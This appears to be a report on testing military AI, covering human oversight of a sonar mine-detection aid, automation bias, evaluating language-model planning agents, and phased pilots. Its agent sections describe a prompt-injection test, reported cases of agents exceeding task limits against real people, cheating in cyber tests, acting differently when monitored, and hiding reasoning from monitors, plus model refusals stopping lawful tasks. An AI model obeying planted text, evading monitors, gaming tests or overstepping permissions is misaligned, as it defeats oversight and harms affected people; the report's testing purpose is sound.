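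All three phrases depend on context, which is one reason to doubt that anyone can measure them. A minute may be enough time to review a sonar mark but far too little to review a strike on a building. The decision may also have no single right answer. Two careful officers can disagree when weighing a target's military value against the likely harm to civilians, and a tester cannot simply mark one of them wrong. People also behave differently in an exercise because nobody will die if they approve too quickly.

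Testers can observe many of the conditions for human control. The European Defence Agency wants operators to know when they are in control and when they have ceded it, and testers can check this by pausing a trial and asking them. Testers can also record how long an operator had to decide, what information was on the screen, and whether an order to abort reached the weapon in time.

Such tests are better at showing that operators lack control than that they have it. Operators who approve nearly every false target when given ten seconds lack control under any reasonable definition. But even operators who catch nearly all of them have shown only some of what control requires, since their moral judgment may still be poor. A ministry can therefore use test results to reject a system, but lawyers and commanders still have to judge whether operators have meaningful control over a system that passes.

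### What experiments say about reliance on AI

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It may lead an operator to accept a false mark, or to overlook a mine because the aid did not mark it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Participants with a reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed wrong advice that valid instruments contradicted. They did worse at monitoring than participants without an aid.

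Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, later studied the problem with Lauren Kahn in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most.

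This pattern should worry a navy that plans a half-day course on its new aid, since a little knowledge may increase reliance. But the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it cannot show what effect a course would have. The participants were also members of the public who were not responsible for standing watch or protecting a ship.

A broader study, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than apart. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23. (A standard deviation measures how widely results typically vary, which allows comparisons between different tasks.) Compared with the better of the two alone, the combinations tended to do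 worse at making decisions and better at creating something.

The study also found that combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to follow the AI. A sonar operator alone finds slightly more mines than the aid, which favours the team, but spotting mines is a decision task, which counts against it. The navy cannot tell from an average over 106 experiments which effect will be stronger on its ships.

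### The person, the aid and the team

The navy therefore runs a trial that compares operators alone, the aid alone, and operators with the aid. If the trial left out operators alone, the navy could see an excellent result from operators with the aid and not know that the operators would have done better alone.

Suppose the trial uses 1,000 recorded encounters with mines. To keep the sum simple, operators accept every correct mark. The table includes two possible results for the team:

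| Arm | Found among the 900 mines that the aid marks | Found among the 100 that it misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 900 | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| Operator alone | 870 | 70 | 940 (94%) |
| Team, if the operator keeps searching | 900 | 70 | 970 (97%) |
| Team, if the operator relies on the aid | 900 | 30 | 930 (93%) |

An unaided operator finds only 70% of the mines that the aid misses, against 97% of the others, because a mine half buried in silt is hard for both to detect. With the aid performing identically, the team's results depend on how carefully operators search. If they search as carefully as before, the team finds 97% of all mines. If relying on the aid means they find only 30% of the mines it misses, instead of 70%, the team finds 93%, which is less than an operator finds without the aid.

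The general formula is

team recall = a × c + (1 − a) × m

where a is the aid's recall, c is the share of correct marks that operators accept, and m is the share of the aid's misses that they catch. With a at 0.90 and c at 1, the team matches the unaided operator's 0.94 when m is 0.40. Operators who catch fewer than 40% of the misses would do better without the aid.

Wrongly rejecting correct marks loses even more mines. A fall of one percentage point in c loses nine mines in every 1,000, while a fall of one point in m loses one. If operators accept 95% of correct marks, they have to catch 85% of the aid's misses to break even, which is a higher share than they find of those mines when they search alone.

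The calculation shows a flaw in the navy's oversight requirement, which set these two shares at 95% and 50%. A team that just meets the requirement has a recall of 90.5%, well below the 94% of an operator alone. The navy should raise both minimums before the trial starts. At 99% and 60%, a team that just meets them would have a recall of 95.1%.

The navy should test all three arms at the same ship speed and report false alarms and the time needed to clear a channel as well as recall. An unaided operator may reach 94% recall only by raising more false alarms or by asking the captain to slow down. The navy might reasonably choose a team that finds 93% of the mines if that team surveys the channel in half the time, because the ship could then survey it again. The second survey would find fewer new mines than the 93% figure suggests, since the remaining mines are harder to find.

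Each operator should work both with and without the aid, so that differences in skill do not distort the comparison. Half should start with the aid and half without it, because people improve with practice and tire as the day goes on. Nobody should see the same recording twice. Testers can also run the aid by itself on all the recordings without taking up any operator's time.

If the trial shows heavy reliance, the navy can change how people use the aid before it gives up on the purchase. One operator could search an unmarked picture while another checks the marks. Based on the figures in the table, the pair would find 97% of mines, since together they find everything that either an operator or the aid finds alone. This would require a second person on every watch. Hiding each mark for the first 20 seconds would require no extra people, but it would use up a third of the time the operator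 has to decide.

### Planted errors

The share of the aid's misses that operators catch determines the outcome of the comparison, but an ordinary trial includes too few misses to measure that share. If a watch includes ten mines, the aid misses one on average. Testers can instead replay recordings on the ship's console and choose how many of the aid's errors each operator will encounter.

The simplest way to test whether operators notice mines that a detection aid misses is to delete some of its correct marks at random, but this makes the test too easy. The aid found most of those mines because they are easy to see. An unaided operator would find 97% of them, but only 70% of the mines that the aid really misses. Testers should therefore use recordings in which the aid made real errors, from waters that the operators do not know.

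Testers also have to keep the aid's errors about as rare as they will be at sea. An operator who sees the aid miss half the mines in the first hour will stop relying on it and start searching properly. Some of the watches in the trial should contain no mines at all, because a real watch usually has none, and an operator who expects ten will probably search harder than one who expects none.

Suppose 30 operators each stand four watches, with ten mines per watch, and the aid misses one mine in each watch. The operators catch 36 of those 120 misses, or 30%. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 22% and 39%, and the top of that range is just below the 40% the team needs to match an unaided operator. The real range is somewhat wider because four results from the same person, like repeated passes over one mine, are not fully independent. This result would give the navy no good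 reason to think the aid helps, though it would not prove that the aid makes the crew worse.

The test needs false marks too. At two an hour, each operator sees eight in a four-hour watch and 960 over the whole trial. Testers must report both how many of these the operators reject and how many correct marks they accept, because an operator who rejected everything would score perfectly on false marks but dismiss every mine the aid had found.

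Reliance can take time to develop. The European Defence Agency warns that greater use of AI in training may lead to over-reliance and blind spots. An operator may check everything on the first day with the aid and very little after a month of accurate marks. The navy should therefore repeat the test with people who have used the aid for several weeks. It should tell them that the trial contains errors, but not when or how many. Testers must never hide a mark for a real mine while the ship is moving.

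An eye tracker can help explain a bad result. DoD calls for physiological measurements of operators, and one of the most useful here is the share of the unmarked picture that they look at. If that share falls from 80% without the aid to 30% with it, the operators have largely stopped searching. If it hardly changes and they still miss the mines, the cause may be the display or the mines themselves.

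### Time, stopping and taking over

An operator who spots an error also needs time to act on it. The navy allows 60 seconds for each mark. In a trial, an operator might take 15 seconds to notice the mark, 10 to open the image, 20 to decide and 10 to warn the captain, or 55 in total. An average doesn't show how many decisions took too long, so the testers report the share completed within 60 seconds.

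This schedule can fail when two marks appear at once. If both appear at the minimum distance of 204 metres and the operator deals with them in turn, the second warning comes after 110 seconds. By then a ship moving at 5 knots has travelled 283 metres and passed the second mine. The navy could slow the ship whenever a second mark appears, or train operators to stop the ship before examining the marks.

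A test of the stop button should check whether operators use it when they need to, as well as whether it works. Testers could introduce a fault that displays every mark 60 metres to the left of its echo, then record how many operators switch the aid off and how long they take. Other operators should work with a fault-free aid, because repeatedly switching off good software is also a problem. The officers who normally give the orders should take part, because a junior operator who would stop the aid when alone may hesitate if the captain is in a hurry, or may think that stopping it needs permission.

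The European Defence Agency wants operators to know what an autonomous weapon is likely to do if it loses its connection, for example whether it will continue to its target, choose a new one, hover until the link returns or abort. Testers can cut a drone's link without warning, ask the operator to write down what the drone will do, and compare the answer with what it does. The same mistake in combat would be dangerous even if the drone behaved as designed, because a commander might send troops into an area that the drone is still attacking.

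The hardest moment may be the handover when conditions leave the operating envelope. Once waves pass 2.5 metres, the aid greys out its marks, and an operator who has mostly been checking marks for three hours has to search by eye in the worst weather of the watch. Suppose these operators find 80% of mines in their first ten minutes, while colleagues who have searched by eye all along find 94%. At 5 knots, the ship would cover about 1.5 kilometres at the lower detection rate. The navy could cut that distance to about 600 metres by slowing to 2 knots, or ask the second ship to search the stretch again.

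Recall may also fall before the aid reaches its limit, perhaps already at 2.3 metres, with no warning on the screen. Handover trials should therefore approach the limit gradually and record whether operators start searching more carefully before the tone sounds.

### Whether people can keep up with targeting

Critics of military AI doubt that human checks can keep up with modern targeting. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military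 facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check can take longer than that if several people work at once. If each target took one person ten minutes to check, the whole list would take 167 hours of work, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A force that can launch 1,000 attacks could find those people. If reviewers do not have ten minutes per target, the likely reason is that commanders have not staffed the work or are unwilling to wait for it.

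The school strike suggests a different weakness, since an analyst who checked the target against the same outdated records would have confirmed the mistake, however long the check took. A useful check needs independent evidence, such as a recent image. Testers can plant errors in the source data as well as in the software's output, then see whether anyone finds them.

Some deadlines are too short for extra staff to help. A crew may have 20 seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Defenders of faster systems say people can exercise judgment earlier, by setting limits before the system acts. Armies already accept this for homing missiles that nobody guides after launch. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's directive treats these as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target beforehand. The European Defence Agency suggests that an operator could instruct an autonomous weapon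 never to fire on people within a target area. American policy also has to take account of what adversaries are doing, Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS, because the United States will have to respond to their new capabilities.

Limits set in advance can fail in two ways. The system may break them, as when it is told never to fire on people but its software fails to recognise a person, or conditions may change after the commander sets them. For example, a commander might allow a drone to attack any vehicle on a stretch of road that is currently empty of civilians. If civilian cars use the road at random, once every five hours on average, the chance that one appears is about 3% within ten minutes and 33% within two hours (1 − e^(−0.4)). An order that was well judged when given can therefore become much riskier while it is still in force.

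Testers can measure most of what the two sides disagree about for any given system. They need to know how long people have to stop the effect after the system produces its output, and how long trained people need for a check that catches most planted errors. If people have 20 minutes and a good check takes 10, the critics' objection does not apply, provided that commanders supply the staff. If they have only 20 seconds, a person's approval adds little protection, and the safety case has to rely on the limits.

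The pass marks should then apply to those limits. Testers can place protected objects, such as dummy ambulances, in the permitted area and count how often the system selects one. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials with no attack on an ambulance would put the rate below about 1%. Testers also need records of how quickly the area changes, to decide when an order should expire. A ministry that cannot produce either kind of evidence has not shown that people control the system, whether they approve each target or set the limits beforehand.

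## Evaluating language models and agents for defence use

The sonar aid does one narrow task, and a tester can count its hits and misses. Defence ministries also buy *language models*, which write text in reply to a request, and *agents*, which are language models that use tools such as databases and email to work through a task in many steps. DoD's 2024 manual for operational testers covers neither, because the department excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

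The exclusion probably does not exempt anyone from testing, because the manual implements a broader instruction on operational tests. But it leaves testers without an approved method for models that are already in use. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

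### Guidance and law on language models

The British directive covers language models but sets no numerical requirements, so a project team would have to decide how many times to repeat a request and how to grade the answers.

American rules may change, since the defence authorisation act for 2027 was still a bill in early December 2026. A project team should check the Senate Armed Services Committee's text for any provisions on language models.

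In the meantime, some of the American manual's procedures suit language models too. Testers can withhold an independent test set from the supplier, test the model inside the complete system, and count how often the system does something nobody asked for. That count matters more for an agent than for the sonar aid, which can do little except mark a picture.

### What changes in the test

Suppose the navy wants an agent that drafts plans for clearing mines from a channel. An officer names the channel and the deadline. The agent looks up earlier surveys, tides and available ships, runs a route-planning program and writes the plan, which the officer approves or rejects. The work takes about 20 steps.

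| | Sonar aid | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Marks on a picture | A plan that could take many acceptable forms |
| Same input twice | Normally the same marks | Possibly two different plans |
| What it can affect | The operator's display | Any database, program or mailbox it has permission to use |
| Updates | The navy installs them | The supplier may install them on its own servers |

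A planning task has no single right answer, but the navy can use a program to check much of the plan, including whether it covers the whole channel, uses the correct tides and assigns only ships that are fit for sea. Officers who don't know which model wrote the plan judge the rest. A plan with even one dangerous error should fail, however well written it is.

If the agent drafts ten plans for each of 100 tasks, and two officers each spend ten minutes grading every plan, they need a combined 333 hours. They could instead grade a random sample of 150 plans in a combined 50 hours. Another language model could grade the rest, provided that the navy first compares the model's grades with the officers' on the sample.

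Each task needs ten drafts because an average can hide very different behaviour. Suppose two agents each produce a good plan 95% of the time across 100 tasks. The first always fails on the same five tasks, while the second has a 5% chance of failing on each draft of every task. Over ten drafts, the first agent succeeds every time on 95 tasks and the second on about 60 (0.95¹⁰). The navy could exclude the five tasks from the first agent's operating envelope, but it could not predict when the second agent would fail.

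Permissions determine how much harm an error can do. An agent that can only read databases and write drafts can mislead an officer, but if it can also send orders, its error could move a ship. Tight permissions can also slow work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an American official says that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a commercial model. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it explains why users will press for wider permissions.

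Testers should try to make the agent exceed its permissions. They might hide a sentence in a survey report that tells the agent to email the plan to an outside address. A person would ignore the sentence, but a language model may treat text in a document as an instruction.

A test can cause harm if the agent has access to real systems. During a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents went beyond the limits of their task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began to monitor runs live and reviewed its test designs, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). To avoid similar harm, the navy should test its agent on a copy of the mail system that cannot reach any ship.

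### Twenty steps in a row

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

| Each step right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, the agent must get about 99.5% of its steps right. Checks during the task can provide some of this accuracy. If a program catches half of the errors and the agent then corrects them, the effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the agent completes 60% of its tasks. If the program catches nine errors in ten, the agent completes 90%.

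The 36% figure assumes that errors at each step are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten, but on the tenth gets each step right only half the time, perhaps because the survey is in an unfamiliar format. It still gets 95% of steps right, but completes about 90% of its tasks instead of 36%. Errors can also spread, as when an agent reads the wrong tide table and bases every later step on it. The navy should therefore measure how many whole tasks the agent completes, and use the results for single steps to find where it goes wrong.

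### Single tries and consistent success

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a study by Google researchers, shows how much a good average can hide. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

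| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Expected if all 16 tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 percentage points on a single try, but by more than 29 when each model must be right on every try. A buyer who looked only at single-try results might consider them nearly equal.

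The last column is a prediction calculated from the single-try rates. Every model did better than predicted, because failures cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the other half from questions it answered correctly only sometimes. The navy should therefore not count ten runs of one planning task as ten independent trials, just as it should not count ten sonar images of one mine that way.

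Failure on one variant of a question barely predicted failure on another close variant. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four variants were unrelated. A tester who tries only one wording of a request therefore learns little about whether the agent can handle a slightly different one.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. This makes the set unusually hard for models, so these rates do not estimate how often a model fails at ordinary work. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, so the questions were not trivial for them either. The researchers did not measure whether the same person would be right 16 times in a row.

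About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, most often from misjudging a position, direction or path, or from miscounting. An agent that plans routes should therefore receive coordinates as text where possible, rather than a picture of a chart. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the problem instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. The navy can test for this by changing one detail of a standard clearance task, for example by closing part of the channel to the ship for an hour each day.

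Test results also depend on the model's settings. Many models can use more or less computing effort to reason before they answer. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its consistency fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. If the navy accepts an agent at high effort and the supplier later lowers the setting to save money, the test results no longer apply.

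Anthropic's models expressed doubt on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. An officer reviewing a plan might hope for such a warning when the model is wrong, but the researchers did not count how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so these figures can't establish whether the warning is useful. The navy should count expressions of doubt about both correct and wrong answers.

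### A test set built on military tasks

An agent's score on everyday puzzles is weak evidence of how well it can plan mine clearance. To measure that, the navy needs a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with agreed scoring) drawn from its own work. The tasks could be based on the records of 100 past clearance operations and include the information that the planners had at the time. Some tasks should be impossible, for example because no ship could meet the deadline, to test whether the agent reports this instead of writing a confident plan.

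The navy should keep these tasks secret, like any independent test set. For the same reason, Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their questions and withheld the other 432. Published military benchmarks are also limited because they cannot include classified tasks. The navy can use them to eliminate poor models with little effort if it knows who wrote the correct answers and how closely the tasks resemble its own.

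The officers who planned the original operations should not be the only graders, because they may mark down any plan that differs from theirs. The navy could mix their old plans, unlabelled, with the plans being graded. If the graders fail a third of the old plans, either the scoring rules are too strict or those plans were worse than believed.

### When the model may recognise the test

Every test assumes that the system will behave in service as it did in the test. For the sonar aid, the main threat to this assumption is a change in sea conditions. A capable language model may also notice signs of a test, such as an invented ship name or an unusually tidy folder, and respond differently. AISI has found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. More tests of the same kind would not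 solve this problem, because the difference is not due to chance.

The navy can make its tests harder to recognise by sending past requests through the normal system in the normal format. It can also run the same tasks with and without a notice that someone is monitoring the agent. Suppose the agent opens a forbidden database in none of 300 runs with the notice and in six of 300 without it. If the notice made no difference, all six would fall in the second group only about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). Equal results would be weaker evidence that monitoring makes no difference, since the agent might recognise both kinds of run as tests.

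A model can also score highly by breaking the rules. In some of the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to hack into a simulated network and find a hidden string of letters and numbers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it leaves the task's permitted scope or takes a prohibited action, and none of the tests included an instruction to cheat. A planning agent could similarly find the officers' original plan in a test folder and copy it. The navy therefore has to grade the plan and also read the record of what the agent did.

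Evaluators of a system in service need to know whether anyone would notice if it behaved badly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers often monitor an agent with a second language model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block an action before it causes harm (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

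This method is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by the institute's researchers, concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. For example, newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. They are also better at leaving things out of the reasoning they do write down, although the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told them to do it. The institute has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

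Monitors are still worth having, but the navy should not rely on them for its most important limits. If the agent must never send an order to a ship, its account should have no access to the system that sends orders. That limit holds even if the agent hides its intentions from the monitor, and testers can check it without knowing anything about the model.

### The dispute over suppliers' usage limits

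A supplier can limit what customers do with its model through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for models without such limits, which led to a dispute with Anthropic, which supplied its model Claude for classified work. Anthropic insisted on terms restricting Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars the armed forces and their contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

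The Pentagon argues that a lawful military task should not depend on a supplier's consent. Its case is also about reliability. The appeals court that sided with it noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users had requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

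Anthropic argued that its exclusion was arbitrary, unauthorised by law and unconstitutional. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company says the appeals ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Vincent reported in October 2026 that seventeen former officials from both parties had warned in a brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

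Courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, in separate cases under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and in November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would.

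There is little doubt that the Pentagon may buy from another supplier. Even the California ruling left it free to reject Claude because of Anthropic's terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It is harder to say whether the Pentagon may also stop its contractors from using Claude. Outsiders can't easily compare the terms that other suppliers accepted. The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

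Testers count a refusal as a failure to complete the task, whatever the reason. Models can refuse even harmless requests. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, only Anthropic's models refused any of the simple questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.6% of runs. If an agent refused 1% of its steps at random, it would fail to finish 18% of 20-step plans. The navy should measure how often a model refuses the navy's own lawful tasks before signing a contract. If the supplier then retrains the model to refuse less, the model's other answers may change too.

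The dispute also changed how the Pentagon buys models. By early September it had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said relying on one model had been a mistake and the department now wanted several. He also said users of Maven, the targeting system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Neither preference nor speed shows whether the answers are right, so each replacement model needs its own tests. A navy can prepare to switch models if it owns the test tasks, the scoring program and the past results, and can test a new model within days.

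### What a buyer can check on a closed model

The suppliers of many leading models keep the parameters and training data secret. The buyer of such a *closed* model can't look inside it or search its training data for copies of test tasks, but can still make several checks:

| Check | What the navy does | What it still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Runs its own secret tasks on the version and settings it will use | Whether the training data included similar tasks |
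| Consistency | Repeats each task and varies the wording | Failures too rare to appear in that many runs |
| Refusals | Sends lawful requests from real work | Which future requests the model will refuse |
| Permissions | Tries to make the agent exceed them | Whether an attack that nobody tried would work |
| Updates | Repeats a fixed set of tasks before it switches versions | Changes that affect only other tasks |

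The navy should test the version it will receive. The Pentagon's portal offers models that suppliers have tuned for government use, and a commercial version's public scores may not apply to them. The contract should also prevent the supplier from keeping the requests the navy sends during testing, or the test tasks will not stay secret for long.

Model updates are the hardest part to control. Kelly and colleagues lost access to one of their models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, between writing their questions and running the final tests. Google had retired it, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A navy could likewise find that the agent it had accepted had been running on an untested model for weeks. The contract should name a fixed version and require the supplier to give notice of any change and keep the old version available until the navy has tested the new one.

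Suppose the agent completes 190 of 200 fixed tasks with the old version and 178 with the new one. The navy should look at the 20 tasks whose results changed. The new version fails 16 that the old one completed, and completes 4 that the old one failed. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would do worse on 16 or more of those 20 tasks less than 1% of the time. The navy would have good reason to keep the old version. It could describe the failures to the supplier in general terms, but should not hand over the tasks themselves, because it will need them to test the next update.

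## Running a phased pilot and checking the system after fielding

Tests cover days or weeks of a system's behaviour, so they cannot show how a dozen crews will use the sonar aid over a year of bad weather, staff changes and software updates. A pilot lets the navy learn some of this while few ships depend on the aid. The pilot runs in phases separated by *gates*, which are decision points with written conditions for continuing, holding or stopping.

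### Four phases

| Phase | Purpose | Who is at risk | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline trial | Check the aid on recordings from the pilot ships' own sonars and waters | Nobody at sea | Misses, false alarms and delays |
| Shadow mode | Check the aid on live data while nobody acts on its output | Nobody, unless the aid disrupts other equipment | The aid's hidden marks, the operators' reports and the positions of dummy mines |
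| Supervised use in a narrow envelope | See how crews work with the aid where its errors can do little harm | Crews of the pilot ships | The above, plus operators' decisions, warnings and the results of the second survey |
| Wider use | Add ships and harder conditions step by step | More crews, and the ships that follow them through the channel | The same data for each ship and condition, plus incident reports |

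In *shadow mode*, the ship's operators search as usual and cannot see the aid's marks. Analysts later compare the marks with the operators' results. This tests the aid with real noise, faults and routes at almost no risk.

The comparison can overstate the aid's performance if the navy does not know where all the mines are. In the earlier oversight example with 1,000 mines, operators alone found 940 and the aid found 900. Together they found 970 and missed 30. If analysts counted only the 970 mines found, the aid's recall would appear to be 93% instead of 90%. A standard method estimates the true total from the overlap between two searches. Here the overlap is 870 mines, so the estimate is 940 × 900 / 870, or about 972, which implies that only about 2 mines were missed by both searches instead of 30. The method assumes that the two searches miss mines independently, but half-buried mines are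 hard for both to find. The ships therefore have to pass dummy mines at positions that the crews do not know.

Shadow mode also cannot show whether operators come to rely on the marks, because operators never see them. It cannot show how the planning agent's plans would have turned out either, because nobody carries them out.

### Gates for the sonar aid

The navy might set these gates:

| Phase | To enter | To move on | Stop rule | Who decides |
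|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline trial | The aid has passed its acceptance, resilience and oversight tests | At most 11 misses on 180 recorded mines, and at most 176 false alarms in 100 hours | The model file differs from the accepted version | Head of minehunting trials |
| Shadow mode, 2 ships | The aid has passed the offline trial and cannot control other equipment | 52 points in the sequential test described below | −29 points, or any disruption of another system | Head of minehunting trials |
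| Supervised use, 4 ships | Crews have finished training, and a second ship surveys every channel | No severe failure in 200 missions with the aid, and crews find at least as many dummy mines with it as without it | One severe failure | Fleet commander |
| Wider use, 12 ships | Trials have covered each new condition | At most two severe failures in 3,000 missions | Two severe failures in a month, or 15 misses among a month's 120 dummy mines | Head of the navy |

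In the supervised phase, ships use the aid only by day, over mud or sand, in waves below 1.25 metres. A severe failure means that the crew gets no warning for more than a minute after the aid stops working or conditions leave its operating envelope. Missing a single mine does not count, because the navy already expects the aid to miss some. After a severe failure, a stop rule pauses the pilot until the navy has found the cause. If the repair changes the model, the count of clean missions restarts from zero.

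A safety officer outside the project team can stop any phase without asking the official who decides at the gate, and any captain can switch off the aid on their own ship. Only the official at the gate can restart the pilot.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends a similar approach called *task-based certification*. Testers certify a system for limited operations and specific tasks, then add tasks as the evidence grows. They withhold certification for any task without enough evidence. The guidebook also advises programmes to write down their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of system behaviour before deployment. The guidebook covers only systems that act physically, but the method also suits decision aids. It acknowledges that judging complex tasks can be subjective.

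A hazard review before the live phases can reveal problems that formal approvals missed. The guidebook describes one for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Before the flight tests, experts mapped how control passes between people and software, then asked what harm each command could do if it came too early, too late or not at all. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between person and machine. These findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

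### What 200 clean missions prove

Suppose the supervised phase ends with no severe failure in 200 missions. By the 3/n rule from the acceptance tests, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. If twelve ships then used the aid on a total of 2,400 missions a year, that rate would mean 36 severe failures a year.

To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, the navy needs about 3,000 missions without a failure. That would take four ships seven and a half years if together they complete 200 missions with the aid every six months. A pilot of 200 missions without a failure also barely distinguishes a good aid from an excellent one. The chance of that result is 82% at a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 98% at one in 10,000.

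The navy can get more evidence about rare failures by causing them on purpose. Testers can cut the sonar feed 3,000 times in a laboratory within weeks and count how often the warning fails. These tests cover only the faults the testers thought of, so the second survey should continue after the pilot. A peacetime pilot also does not test the system against an enemy, however many missions it includes.

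### Looking at the results too often

Project teams usually check a pilot's results as they come in, which does no harm unless they let a good week end the test. Suppose the navy checks a borderline aid at ten evenly spaced points in a long trial and accepts it the first time the running total meets a 95% pass mark. The chance of accepting it is about 17%, compared with 5% for a single check at the end, because a lucky run at any of the ten checks can end the trial. With five checks, the chance is about 13%.

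The navy can correct for this by fixing the number of looks in advance and making each one harder to pass. With five looks, it can set the bar so that a borderline aid has about a 1.7% chance of passing at each one, which keeps its overall chance of passing near 5%.

A *sequential test* goes further and allows a look after every mine. The navy compares two possibilities, a good aid with a recall of 0.95 and a borderline one with a recall of 0.90. The good aid is slightly more likely to find any given mine (0.95 / 0.90 = 1.056) but only half as likely to miss it (0.05 / 0.10). About 13 finds are needed to offset one miss, since 1.056¹³ is about 2. The score therefore rises by 1 for every dummy mine the aid finds and falls by 13 for every miss:

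- At 52 points the aid passes, because the results are then about 16 times as likely from the good aid as from the borderline one.
- At −29 points or below it fails, because the results are then about five times as likely from the borderline aid.
- Between these limits the test continues.

An aid that misses nothing passes after 52 mines, and one that misses three of the first 13 fails. A borderline aid passes just under 5% of the time and a good one about 83% of the time, nearly the same as in the acceptance test with 180 mines. But the sequential test needs only about 125 mines on average for the good aid and about 70 for the borderline one. Some tests will run much longer, so the navy should also set a maximum, such as 400 mines, and fail any aid that has not passed by then.

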